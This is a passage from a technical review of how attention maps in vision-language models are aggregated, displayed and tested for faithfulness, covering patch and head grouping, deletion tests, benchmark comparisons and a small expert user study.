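*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) uses a ratio of this type for each head, which is above 1 when the head favours the region relevant to the question. When the prompt asked for sequential reasoning, attention spread beyond those regions and accuracy fell. The choice between sum and mean also affects comparisons of text with images. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, *Look on Demand* (2026) reports total attention as well as scores per token, since the image has far more tokens than the text. Even in total, the image received more attention than the text only in the early layers.

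Other scores depend on the brightest patch. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) divides a region's mean attention by the maximum over the whole image. If B's patches are the brightest, B scores 1 and A scores 0.16. If a sink token elsewhere receives 0.20, the scores drop to 0.125 and 0.02, even though the attention on both regions is unchanged.

A sink inside a region can also distort the region's mean. Suppose one patch in A holds 0.202 and the other 99 hold 0.002 each. A's mean is still 0.004, but its median is 0.002 and its maximum is 0.202. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) summarises image-token scores in several such ways, and describes the median as robust to outliers and the maximum as emphasising extreme responses. When the mean is well above the median, the region's individual patches are worth inspecting.

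Relevance maps can also contain negative values, and a region's score depends on how the code treats them. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compared several treatments on four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It measured only agreement with human gaze, by checking whether the scores inside boxes predicted where people looked before a sentence named the object. Discarding negative values gave a consistent effect in all four models. Shifting the scores did so in three, and applying a softmax did so in only two.

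### Grouping before or after the cut

A display often needs both a cut-off and groups, and the result depends on which comes first. If the code first applies a cut-off of 0.02 to each patch, all 100 patches of region A disappear, since each has only 0.004, while region B remains. A reader would conclude that A received no attention from the word, when it received four times as much as B. If the code first sums the patches in each region and then applies the same cut-off to the regions, both remain.

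If scores are summed first, a large region can pass the cut-off just because of its size. A wall covering 300 of the remaining patches would total about 0.32 even though no part of it stands out. Summing first and then keeping only regions with an area-adjusted score of at least 1 retains A and B and drops the wall, which scores 0.6. The cut-off rules work the same way for regions as for patches.

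*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps a superpixel if a set proportion of its pixels reach the threshold. The method looks for the highest threshold at which the classifier still makes its original prediction from the remaining superpixels alone. This ties the threshold to the classifier's output, and keeping whole superpixels avoids scattered fragments. But the rule can discard a region whose attention is concentrated in a few patches. If ten patches in a region of 100 each have 0.03 of the attention and the others have almost none, the region holds about 0.30 of the total but fails a rule that requires half its patches to reach the threshold.

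### What a group hides

A fixed grid can easily hide region B. If B's four patches lie in one 4 × 4 block, the block's area-adjusted score is 4.1, compared with 14.4 for B alone. If they surround a corner where four blocks meet, each block scores only 1.5. Shifting the object by two patches can therefore change whether it looks prominent, even if its attention stays the same.

Segmentation errors can look like the model's errors. If the software merges a banana with the bowl beneath it and labels the result "bowl", the graph shows a thick line from "banana" to "bowl", and the reader blames the model. Similarly, a box around the wrong cup produces a low score even if the model attended to the right one. Drawing the segment and box outlines over the ungrouped heatmap reveals both errors.

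It is less clear what to do when a segment looks correct to a person but is irrelevant to the model. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) warns that ready-made superpixels may miss what a prediction depends on, so it clusters the classifier's internal activations instead. The resulting regions may be closer to the distinctions the network makes, but they can look odd, and some of the paper's segmentations have no segment for a person in the photo.

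Averaging over heads can erase a difference that each head shows between two regions. Suppose one head gives the left cup 0.9 and the right cup 0.1, and another head does the opposite. The average is 0.5 for each cup, the same as if both heads had weighted the cups equally. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) lists four ways to make one map per word, using the mean or the maximum over heads and over layers. The maximum over heads here is 0.9 for both cups, which shows that each cup got a high weight from at least one head. But the two values add up to 1.8, so they are no longer shares. Printing the range from 0.1 to 0.9 beside the average keeps the shares and still shows that the heads differ.

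### Grouping heads by behaviour

Heads that do similar things are safer to average, if the developer can find them. Li and colleagues collected the patch-to-patch attention of 144 vision transformer heads on 1,000 photos. They set the strongest 1% of weights to 1 and the others to 0, then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it. The codes formed clear clusters when plotted, and the researchers used these to identify 13 patterns, all combinations of diagonals, horizontal lines, vertical lines and blocks in the attention matrix. The diagonal and horizontal patterns mostly came from lower layers and did not depend on the photo's content.

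One head in the first layer made every patch attend to itself, and removing it strongly affected predictions. Two heads close to it in the plot had the same pattern but were much less important. In these heads, each patch's attention to itself was weaker and varied more between photos. The clustering could not separate the heads by attention strength because the first step had discarded this information.

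*DeAR* (2026) groups heads by content instead. It describes each head of an image encoder with a list of phrases, then clusters the phrases without fixing the number of clusters in advance. This gave 12 groups, such as location, animal and photographic style. Heads whose phrases cover several themes go into a mixed class, which is better than forcing each into the nearest group. *Head Pursuit* (2025) also uses heads' outputs, selecting the heads whose outputs align with chosen attributes.

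Grouping heads by layer is a poor substitute for grouping them by function. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested heads for eight functions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other models and found that each function depends on few heads. Heads for mathematics were scattered through the network, while those for inference were more common in higher layers. A group made of all the heads in the late layers would include only some of the inference heads and mix them with unrelated ones.

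Simple rules based on attention are also common. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* divides heads into visually sensitive and visually insensitive groups by their average attention to the image. *Counting Circuits* first requires a head's effect on the answer to exceed a set level. This makes its groups more informative, since *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its contribution to the output.

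### Overview first, details on demand

Grouping does less damage if the reader can undo it. *Hierarchical Aggregation for Information Visualization*, by Elmqvist and Fekete, describes a model in which the data form a tree, with single items at the bottom and larger groups above. The software draws the groups first and opens them on request. A group's mark can show its count, sum, average, extremes, median or full distribution. The number of marks on screen is limited, and the software can use the spare marks to open the groups whose items differ most. With 36 blocks and a limit of 60 marks, it could open one block into its 16 patches, for a total of 51 marks. If region B lay inside one block, that would be the block to open.

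When attention values are grouped, the group's mark can hide an item below it. For example, B is hidden by an average over its block, though a maximum reveals it. Elmqvist and Fekete's view of a group's mark as a faithful abstraction of the items below it is therefore too optimistic for attention.

The same idea works for matrices. *ZAME* (Elmqvist, Do and colleagues) halves the number of rows and columns at each level, so one cell stands for four. It displayed more than 500,000 French Wikipedia articles and the links between them at interactive speed. Four steps would reduce a table of 576 × 576 patches to 36 × 36. But neighbours in the table have to belong together, so *ZAME* reorders the items first. Attention matrices list patches one image row at a time, so after four steps each column would stand for a strip of 16 patches, and some strips would run from the end of one image row into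 the next. Sorting the patches by block or segment beforehand avoids this.

A closed group also needs outside cues about what it contains, so that readers have a reason to open it. UNH VisLab's *VTDP* requires such cues, and it opens a group with a click and closes it with a reverse operation. In an attention visualisation, the brightest patch in each region would be a useful cue.

An overview is less misleading if it also shows the size of each group and keeps an "everything else" category. Without sizes, a mark for 100 patches looks the same as a mark for four. If the display drops "everything else" and rescales, A appears to receive 80% of the attention and B 20%, although half of it went elsewhere. Labels such as "A: 100 patches, 0.40", "B: 4 patches, 0.10" and "rest: 472 patches, 0.50" show both details in little space.

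No published study appears to have measured whether people read grouped attention displays faster or more accurately than ungrouped ones. The nearest evidence is feedback from six experts who tried VisQA. All six rated the interactive attention matrix as its most useful part. Four considered the statistics for a head over the whole dataset the least useful, because they were hard to understand, and two felt overwhelmed at first. *Dodrio*, which pairs an overview of head roles with detailed views for text models, supports its design with case studies.

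### Several images and video

When the input contains several photos, the tokens of each photo form a natural group. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) scores the attention to each photo in each layer, then combines the scores from the last layers to find the photo the model focuses on. On easy tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B focused on the right photo in every question it answered correctly. One bar per photo and layer is enough to show these scores.

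In a decoder, however, the second photo's tokens can also take in information from the first photo's tokens. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 500 photo pairs with a correct caption, a caption for the other photo and one that merged the two. The probability of choosing the merged caption rose when both photos were in the input. Attention to the second photo's tokens can therefore bring in content from the first.

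A separate display can show attention between photos. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) studies how Qwen3-VL-8B compares options in a second image with a reference region in the first. Each option gets a heatmap over the first image, averaged over 32 heads, and all the maps in a row share one colour scale. The scale uses square roots, so weights of 0.04 and 0.64 appear as 0.2 and 0.8. This makes weak attention easier to see but understates differences, so the attention shares are also printed as numbers. In one example with exact copies, 53% of the matching option's attention to the first image went to the reference region. For a wrong option, 6% went to the reference region and 55% to that option's own copy. On other items, wrong options also attended mostly to the reference region, so showing only this example would be misleading.

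For video, the usual group is a frame. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) adds up the attention on each frame in each layer and calls the frame with the most attention the anchor frame. Masking experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B suggested that this frame mainly draws excessive attention and suppresses the contribution of the others. In a bar chart of attention per frame, a tall bar may therefore be the video equivalent of a bright attention sink in an image, and readers need to see the other frames' bars to judge it.

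Frame totals do not show where in a frame the attention went. *Map the Flow* (2025) shows a row of heatmaps, one per frame, for single words in the question such as "first" or "left". In the unmodified model, the maps change with the action. With attention between frames blocked, the maps looked the same in every frame. Showing the frame totals alongside a row of heatmaps for one chosen word gives both an overview and details.

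*ATLAS* (2026) extracts attention at two levels of detail to outline objects in videos. It runs the model on all sampled frames together, with a small token budget (for example, 64 visual tokens), and on each frame separately, with a large one (for example, 1,024). A display could use the joint run for its overview and the single-frame runs for its details. The model has no access to the other frames in the single-frame runs, so the caption would have to state that opening a frame shows a different computation from the one in the overview.

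### Long reasoning outputs

A 250-token response about a photo with 576 patches has 144,000 word-to-image weights per head. Grouping the tokens into 20 sentences and the patches into 36 regions reduces this to 720. *Thought Anchors* (2025) groups the text side for language models that reason in writing. It turns each head's attention weights into a sentence-by-sentence matrix by averaging over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. This also divides by the length of the receiving sentence, so a 40-token sentence with a total weight of 0.20 scores 0.005, while a 5-token sentence with a total of 0.10 scores 0.02. The code then averages how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Heads that concentrate on a few sentences can be identified by their high kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a distribution.

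Only some sentences in a model's reasoning should refer to the image. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* splits the reasoning at sentence ends and labels each step as planning, observing, deducing or none of these. Only observing steps get a region score, so a step such as "Now I add the two numbers" is not penalised for not referring to the image.

The simplest display is a curve showing the image's share of attention for each generated token, as in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025). To compare responses of different lengths, the paper averages over layers and cuts every response after 250 tokens, which keeps almost all of each one. With longer reasoning, the same cut would remove the answer at the end. Plotting one value per sentence instead shows the whole response.

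*ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) groups reasoning text without using attention. An external language model divides the text into labelled and summarised steps according to a taxonomy, and the tool draws them as nested areas or as a timeline. Colouring each step by its share of image attention would link the steps to the photo. The labels would still come from a second model, so a reader should be able to open a step and check its wording.

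## Testing whether a map is faithful

A map can be easy to read and still highlight parts of the photo that the answer did not depend on. In 2019, three papers about text models disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Each paper changed something different in the model, and tests on vision-language models still work by changing something and checking whether the answer changes.

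### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the attention weights of trained networks and nothing else. The networks mostly processed a text with a recurrent layer, which takes words in order, and then applied one attention step before predicting, for example, whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random. They also searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output, and they often found some.

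One cause is that different inputs can have similar value vectors. If "good" and "great" have the same value vector and get weights of 0.6 and 0.1, swapping the weights changes nothing, because the network still adds 0.7 times that vector. The patches of one banana are probably similar too, so which of them is brightest may mean little, even if the answer depends on the total weight on the fruit. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) raises the same objection for vision-language models and warns that such maps may be plausible but only weakly faithful.

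Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights in a text classifier to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But when they removed weights from highest to lowest, they often had to remove many before the decision changed. Ranking the weights by gradient multiplied by weight required fewer removals. The relevance maps of Chefer and colleagues use the same product.

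Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's substitute weights. They trained a second model to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder than finding new weights for each text separately. They also tried making all the weights equal. Accuracy hardly fell on some datasets, so those datasets could not show whether attention matters. They then built the learned weights into a simpler network that processes each word on its own. This network did better with the original model's weights than with the second model's, so the original weights had captured something about the task. They argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

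These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Trained weights carry some information about what matters, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular text. *VAttnPO* (2026) gives a similar account of recent work on vision-language models. Its pilot study found that masking image tokens of different attention rank had different effects on the model's behaviour, even between groups of tokens with the same average position, but an individual map still needs its own test.

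### How to run a deletion test

The developer first fixes the share of the photo to remove, say an eighth, before looking at any results. The code then covers the highest-ranked eighth of the map with grey and asks the question again. Over a set of questions that the model answered correctly with the full photo, the change rate is

C(map) = number of changed answers / number of questions

Covering any part of a photo can affect the model's answer, so the code repeats the test with random regions of the same size. The evidence for the map is C(map) − C(random).

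*AnswerMap* shows why the comparison with random removals matters. It took cases where Qwen3-VL-4B had answered "yes" when asked whether an object was in the photo, and deleted the region that its own map ranked highest. When the object was really there, this changed 41.0% of the answers, compared with 1.4% for random deletions. When the model had hallucinated the object, the figures were 69.5% and 11.2%. Random deletions were therefore eight times as likely to change a hallucinated answer as a correct one. The 69.5% partly reflects this fragility, so it does not by itself show that hallucinated objects are better anchored in the photo.

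The shape of the random region matters too, especially for models with many tokens. With 36 object tokens, removing four at random takes out the banana in 11% of cases. With 576 patches, removing an eighth (72 patches) scattered at random takes out about 6 of the banana's 50 patches and hardly ever hides the fruit. A map whose top patches form one block would beat this control with the block almost anywhere on an object. Moving the map's own mask to a different place is a fairer control because it keeps the mask's size and shape.

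For a single photo, the developer can compare the map's mask with 19 such random masks. If the map is no better than chance, its mask has only a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the probability of the answer more than every random mask does.

A change in the answer may also come from general damage to the photo. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) therefore calls for a contrast that cancels the side effects of an intervention. For the kitchen photo, a second question could provide this contrast. Hiding the banana should affect the answer to "What colour is the banana?" but not to "Is there a mug?" The paper also requires deterministic output, so that the answer doesn't vary by chance, and, for tests on heads, many random draws of heads from similar depths, since removing early and late heads does different amounts of damage.

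The method used to mask cells also needs checking. If covering cells with grey squares changes the answer but blurring the same cells does not, the model may be reacting to the squares themselves.

The last step is to randomise the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same map, so their maps could not have reflected anything the classifier had learned. A map that changes meets only a minimum requirement. *AnswerMap* uses a check that takes less work, changing the photo instead of the model. When the photo came from another question, the map no longer agreed with where the model had pointed in the original. This shows that the map depends on the photo, but not that it depends on what the model learned.

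Finally, the developer has to decide whether to delete pixels or tokens. Covering pixels changes the photo before the vision encoder processes it, while masking a token only stops the decoder from reading that position after encoding. If the decoder reads the banana's colour from a patch of table, a map that highlights this patch is faithful to the decoder. But painting over that part of the table may not change the output, because the encoder can still encode the banana's colour at another position. A raw attention map can therefore pass a token test and fail a pixel test. The pixel test is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know which part of the photo mattered.

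### Deletion results for seven kinds of map

*AnswerMap* compares its probe, which shows the model one band of the photo at a time, with most of the methods described so far. It puts all maps for Qwen3-VL-4B on the same 8 × 8 grid and deletes the eight highest-scoring cells. The test uses 400 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photos, and 800 from GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. The numbers are percentages of correct answers that changed after the deletion.

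| What the code deleted | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blur | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the band probe's map | 53.4 | 54.0 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Top of the occlusion map | 48.8 | 49.0 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Top of gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8 | 36.5 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Top of the token activation map | 33.2 | 32.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Top of attention, best layer | 18.8 | 19.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
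| Top of attention, last layer | 18.3 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Top of attention rollout | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Random region outside all the maps' regions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Grey and blur gave almost the same results. On TextVQA, the regions picked out by the best layer's attention mattered more than twice as often as random ones, while rollout did barely better than chance. On GQA, no attention map did better than a random region. Gradient-weighted relevance, which also starts from attention weights, did far better on both datasets, so the weights become much more informative once the gradient links them to an answer.

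The two random rows also differ, in that a uniformly random region sometimes hits the evidence, while a random region chosen to avoid every map's region rarely does. The uniformly random region is the fairer comparison, because the other control makes all the methods look better.

The probe's developers ran this comparison, and the probe's lead over occlusion is less secure than it looks in the table. On TextVQA the gap is 4.6 percentage points, but with 400 questions or fewer, each method's rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On three other models the gap is less than one point: 51.1 to 50.3 on Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8 to 45.0 on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 50.4 to 50.0 on InternVL3.5-8B. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage, because it makes its map by greying out cells, as the test does. On all the models, greying out the regions either method picked changed far more answers than greying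 out random regions, which changed 7% to 10%.

The comparison also left out the best attention maps a developer could draw. Its maps come from a whole layer or from rollout, and none uses the few localisation heads that Kang and colleagues selected. *AnswerMap* attributes the poor results of attention to sink tokens. The best layer was chosen from 36 using a sample of the object descriptions in the agreement test below, so another layer might have done better in the deletion test. The results are a warning about the maps that software draws by default, but they don't show how well a map from selected heads with the sinks removed would do.

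*AnswerMap* also tested the opposite of deletion by giving the model an enlarged crop of the map's top region along with the photo. Accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random crop lowered it to 89.0%. The abstract reports that the map's crop fixed half of the wrong answers, but there were only 42 of these and random crops fixed 38% of them, so the map's advantage was about five answers.

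### Agreement with the model's own pointing

The second test in *AnswerMap* compares the map with where the model itself points, and needs no deletion. *AnswerMap* also uses this comparison to choose the number of bands. The score here is AUC, the probability that the map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance.

On 800 descriptions of objects, Qwen3-VL-4B's best attention layer scored 0.380, which is worse than chance, and rollout scored 0.457. The probe scored 0.824, or 0.853 when it combined grids of three and five bands. Gradient-weighted relevance, occlusion and the token activation map all scored between 0.64 and 0.70. Attention does not always score this low. On the 8B model of the same family, the best attention layer was the strongest baseline listed, at 0.634, compared with 0.823 for the probe.

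A point generated by the model doesn't show which part of the image caused its answer. A model can point correctly at a banana and still answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. The probe and the pointing task are also nearly the same, since both involve locating the described object, and this similarity accounts for part of their agreement. Agreement with the model's points and deletion measure different things, as the results show. The token activation map agreed with the points slightly more often than occlusion did (0.693 to 0.649), but deleting the region it highlighted changed far fewer answers. If the two tests disagree about a map, the deletion result is better evidence of whether the map is faithful.

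### A trained grounder that passes the test

Attention did much better in a deletion test in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026). The paper's system, DLR, adds a small network called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it marks a statement to check against the photo. The grounder uses this statement to gather information from the image features and returns 32 vectors, which the model reads before it continues. The grounder's attention map shows where this information came from.

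Zhu and colleagues tested the map on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in photos. Accuracy was 83.8% with the full photo and 77.7% after random masking. When they masked the regions that the grounder attended to, accuracy fell to 36.5%. Random guessing scores about 36%, so the mask had removed practically everything the model needed.

This is compatible with attention doing no better than random on GQA, because the two experiments test different kinds of attention. *AnswerMap* reads the decoder's ordinary attention layers, which pass on many kinds of information and have sinks. DLR's map comes from a module whose only task is to fetch image content for one statement. When the answer was right, training also rewarded the grounder for matching a map from SigLIP, a model that relates images to text. The questions also differ, since the evidence on V* Bench is often one small object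 that a mask can cover completely, while a GQA question may concern a large object or a relation between several. The size of the drop also depends on how much of the photo the masks covered, but the description of the test gives only that both masks had the same number of regions.

DLR's result shows that the highlighted regions contained information the model needed. But that information may not have reached the answer through the grounder, because the language model also receives the photo directly. Hiding a box that a person had drawn around the right object would probably have caused a similar drop. Zhu and colleagues could have tested the grounder's contribution by leaving the photo intact and blocking only the grounder's access to those regions.

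In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with ordinary attention, despite using a larger mask. Masking the top 30% of patches in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that attention is causally necessary, although the sharpness of attention hardly predicted whether an answer was right. The size of the effect is hard to judge without masking a random 30% for comparison, since random masking alone caused a drop of 6.1 points in DLR's test.

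### Averages can hide different kinds of photos

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from averaging over photos. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* that attention is faithful for some inputs and not for others. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their paper, they often found that no single attended region was necessary.

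For example, a map that highlights both bananas in the two-banana photo is right, but it would score close to zero on a test that deletes one region at a time. The developer can therefore delete the top regions one at a time and then together. If only deleting them together changes the answer, the regions are interchangeable. If even that has no effect, the answer probably came from elsewhere.

If an average of 18.8% of answers change, every map might be slightly informative, or about a fifth of the maps might be highly faithful and the rest useless. Plotting the fall in the answer's probability for each photo distinguishes these cases and shows readers how much they can trust the map for a particular photo.

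### When the question is enough for the answer

The words of the question can also make image evidence redundant. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) question whether high benchmark scores show that models rely on the image at all. If the words are enough to answer the question, deleting any part of the photo leaves the answer unchanged.

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) applied the deletion test to the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treated a human-drawn outline of the racket as a perfect explanation and deleted the region inside it. The model's confidence hardly fell, so the outline scored very poorly. They also found that deleting image parts and deleting words gave contradictory rankings of the same methods.

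Their alternative, Synergistic Faithfulness, measures how much photo and question contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. Let f be the probability of the answer. The code removes the top share k of the patches, the top share k of the words, and both, and calculates

syn(k) = f(without both) − f(without the patches) − f(without the words) + f(full input)

It averages this over all values of k and does the same in reverse, starting from an empty input and adding the top parts. The final score is the mean of the two averages. The table shows the formula for one value of k in four invented cases.

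| Case | Full input | Without patches | Without words | Without both | syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs photo and words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The words alone are enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Either alone is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| The map marks irrelevant parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When a question needs both the photo and the words, a correct map gets a high score and an irrelevant one gets zero. If the words alone are enough, both maps get zero. If either the photo or the words would be enough, the correct map scores below the irrelevant one. The measure therefore doesn't solve the problem of redundancy for individual photos, but it is useful for comparing methods on questions that need both photo and words.

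Ky and colleagues evaluated eight explanation methods and a random baseline on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. Their score correlated at 0.92 with exact calculations of the interaction and took a twenty-fourth of the time to compute. They compared the methods using a statistical model that separates the effect of the method from those of the dataset and the vision-language model. AttnLRP had the highest coefficient, 0.029, while the token activation map and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for vision-language models, had 0.008. Ky and colleagues conclude that the newer methods concentrate too much on visually striking objects.

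AttnLRP is described as attention-based, but it starts from the model's output and passes relevance backwards through the layers, with special rules for attention, rather than mapping raw attention weights. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the poor results for attention weights in *AnswerMap*. Gradient-weighted relevance, which likewise works back from the output, also beat the token activation map there, by 36.8% to 33.2% on TextVQA and by 17.1% to 8.8% on GQA.

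The tests of VTRACE point the same way. Yuan and colleagues removed image tokens from the highest rank down and averaged the normalised probability of the original response over all the steps. A faithful ranking should give a low value here, and a high one when the code restores the tokens in the same order. On MMStar, a benchmark designed so that questions need the image, their results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

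| Method | Removing image tokens (lower is better) | Restoring them (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| AttnLRP | 0.384 | 0.563 |
| VTRACE | 0.352 | 0.600 |

Yuan and colleagues also put their own method first. The lead of AttnLRP over rollout is more convincing, because neither method was theirs.

### Unusual photos and the choice of a cut-off

A photo with eight grey squares covering parts of it is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar look of the photo. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training photos as well, then retrained the classifier. If it still did well, it had not needed those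 pixels. Several popular methods for ranking pixels turned out to be no better than choosing them at random.

Retraining a large vision-language model for every explanation method is hardly feasible. It also tests something different, because the new model can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. The practical substitute is to compare the map's mask with random masks of the same size and shape. Both kinds of mask make the image about equally unlike the training images, so a difference in their effects is harder to attribute to the grey squares themselves. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because a grey square over a face may make the image more unusual than one over a wall.

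The share of the image removed can also change the result. An eighth of the photo easily covers a line of writing on a sign but only part of a bus, which may be one reason why every method changed fewer answers on GQA than on TextVQA. At larger shares, almost any mask will cover something important. Which of two maps scores better can also depend on the share. A map that ranks half of the evidence first and the other half last scores better at small shares, but worse at larger ones, than a map that ranks all the evidence in the upper middle. Yuan and colleagues and Ky and colleagues average over all shares, which avoids choosing one but hides these reversals. Plotting the answer's probability at several shares, alongside the curve for random masks, shows them.

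With so many settings, it helps to run more than one kind of test and to include a model that should pass. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) did this for models that read chest X-rays. It first compared how much a heatmap overlapped the marked finding with how much it overlapped boxes that had been shifted, moved far away or resized. It then measured the overlap with outlines drawn by radiologists, and finally covered 256 patches one at a time to see whether those that were bright in the heatmap affected the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all of them, which shows that the tests can be passed.

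### Training attention to match the text

If attention doesn't show what an answer depended on, developers can try to train the model so that it does. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* does this for Qwen3-VL-8B with a method called Self-Saliency. During training on reasoning about photos, a separate detector finds the objects mentioned in each observation step of the model's reasoning. The model gets a reward for correct answers and an additional one if two of its attention heads concentrate on those objects while it writes the step. The researchers chose these heads, both in layer 22 of 36, because agreement between their attention and the text correlated most strongly with correct answers.

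Averaged over 25 benchmarks, the model's score rose from 61.1 to 64.3, but the attention reward contributed only 0.8 points of this gain. Supervised training on worked examples raised the score to 62.7, and reinforcement learning without the attention reward raised it to 63.5. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, the score fell from 63.2 for the original model to 57.1 after training without the attention reward and 55.7 after the full training.

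The reward could rise because the model attended more to what it described, or because it described more of what it already attended to. To separate these effects, the researchers ran the models from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 texts. The two rewarded heads gave the mentioned regions 46.2% of their image attention in both models. The average share across all heads in layer 22 rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. The model's own responses changed much more with training, becoming about a third shorter, with steps that referred to larger regions. Training had mainly taught the model to write about regions its heads already attended to.

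When a model's attention score has served as a training reward, its maps will look more plausible because its text and attention agree more often. A deletion test is still needed to check whether its answers depend on the regions the maps highlight, since the attention score is no longer independent evidence.

The same study measured where in the photo attention tends to go. The numbers below are each zone's share of the attention divided by its share of the area, so a value of 1 means that a zone gets attention in proportion to its size.

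| | Border of the photo | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| Boxes drawn by people around relevant objects | 0.53 | 1.14 |

Attention in all four models was biased towards the border, while the objects people marked as relevant were mostly nearer the centre. The strongest concentrations were in corners, with a ratio of 6.64 at the top left in Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.79 at the top right in GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Rewarding attention to the centre did not improve the scores, so Self-Saliency does more than correct this bias.

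The border bias may also help explain why deleting the top attention cells on GQA changed fewer answers than deleting random ones. Photos seldom show what a question asks about along their edges, so if many of the top cells lie there, a random region is more likely to include the evidence. Comparing the top cells with random regions at the same distance from the edge would show whether attention carries any information beyond this bias.

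## What people can infer from an attention map

If a heatmap highlights the banana in the kitchen photo and the model answers "yellow", a viewer may infer that the model attended to the banana, that its answer is probably right, or that the answer is based on the fruit in the photo rather than the usual colour of bananas. None of these inferences follows from the others. As with the banana repainted green, a map can highlight the right object even when the answer is wrong or based on the object's usual colour.

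### Six experts and six cases

Jaunet and colleagues tested whether people can make such inferences with VisQA. They recruited six deep learning experts who had not worked on the tool. The experts judged the transfer model, which had linked "knife" to two boxes labelled "handle" and which answers 57.8% of GQA questions correctly. Each remote session lasted about two hours and began with a guided introduction. The expert then worked through six photo-question pairs with the model's output hidden, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, what it would answer, and whether it would exploit a bias or reason properly.

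The experts correctly predicted whether the model's answer would be right about 75% of the time, and what the answer would be 61% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who can see the true answer and predicts an error has also predicted the model's answer, so the open questions probably account for the lower score. The experts identified bias with a precision of 75%. Strictly, precision is the share of "bias" verdicts that were right, which leaves out the biased answers that the experts missed. But Jaunet and colleagues compare the figure with 50% for guessing, so they may mean the share of all verdicts that were right.

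Six experts and six cases give 36 predictions per question, and 75% of that is 27. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points if the predictions were independent, but they are not, because all the experts judged the same cases. A single case that misled all six would have lowered the result by 17 points. The researchers also balanced the cases partly by whether the model seemed to them, when they used VisQA, to be exploiting a bias. This may have favoured cases that are easy to read from the display.

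The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. No one made the same predictions from the photo and question alone, so the study cannot show how much the attention maps contributed. An expert who knows these models may expect trouble with "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" without looking at any attention maps.

There was also no true answer to check judgements of bias against. Jaunet and colleagues used the rarity of the question as a substitute, since a model that guesses the most common answer will seldom get a rare one right. However, a model can also reach a common answer by reasoning, or miss a rare one because the detector found no box for the object, as with the hair dryer.

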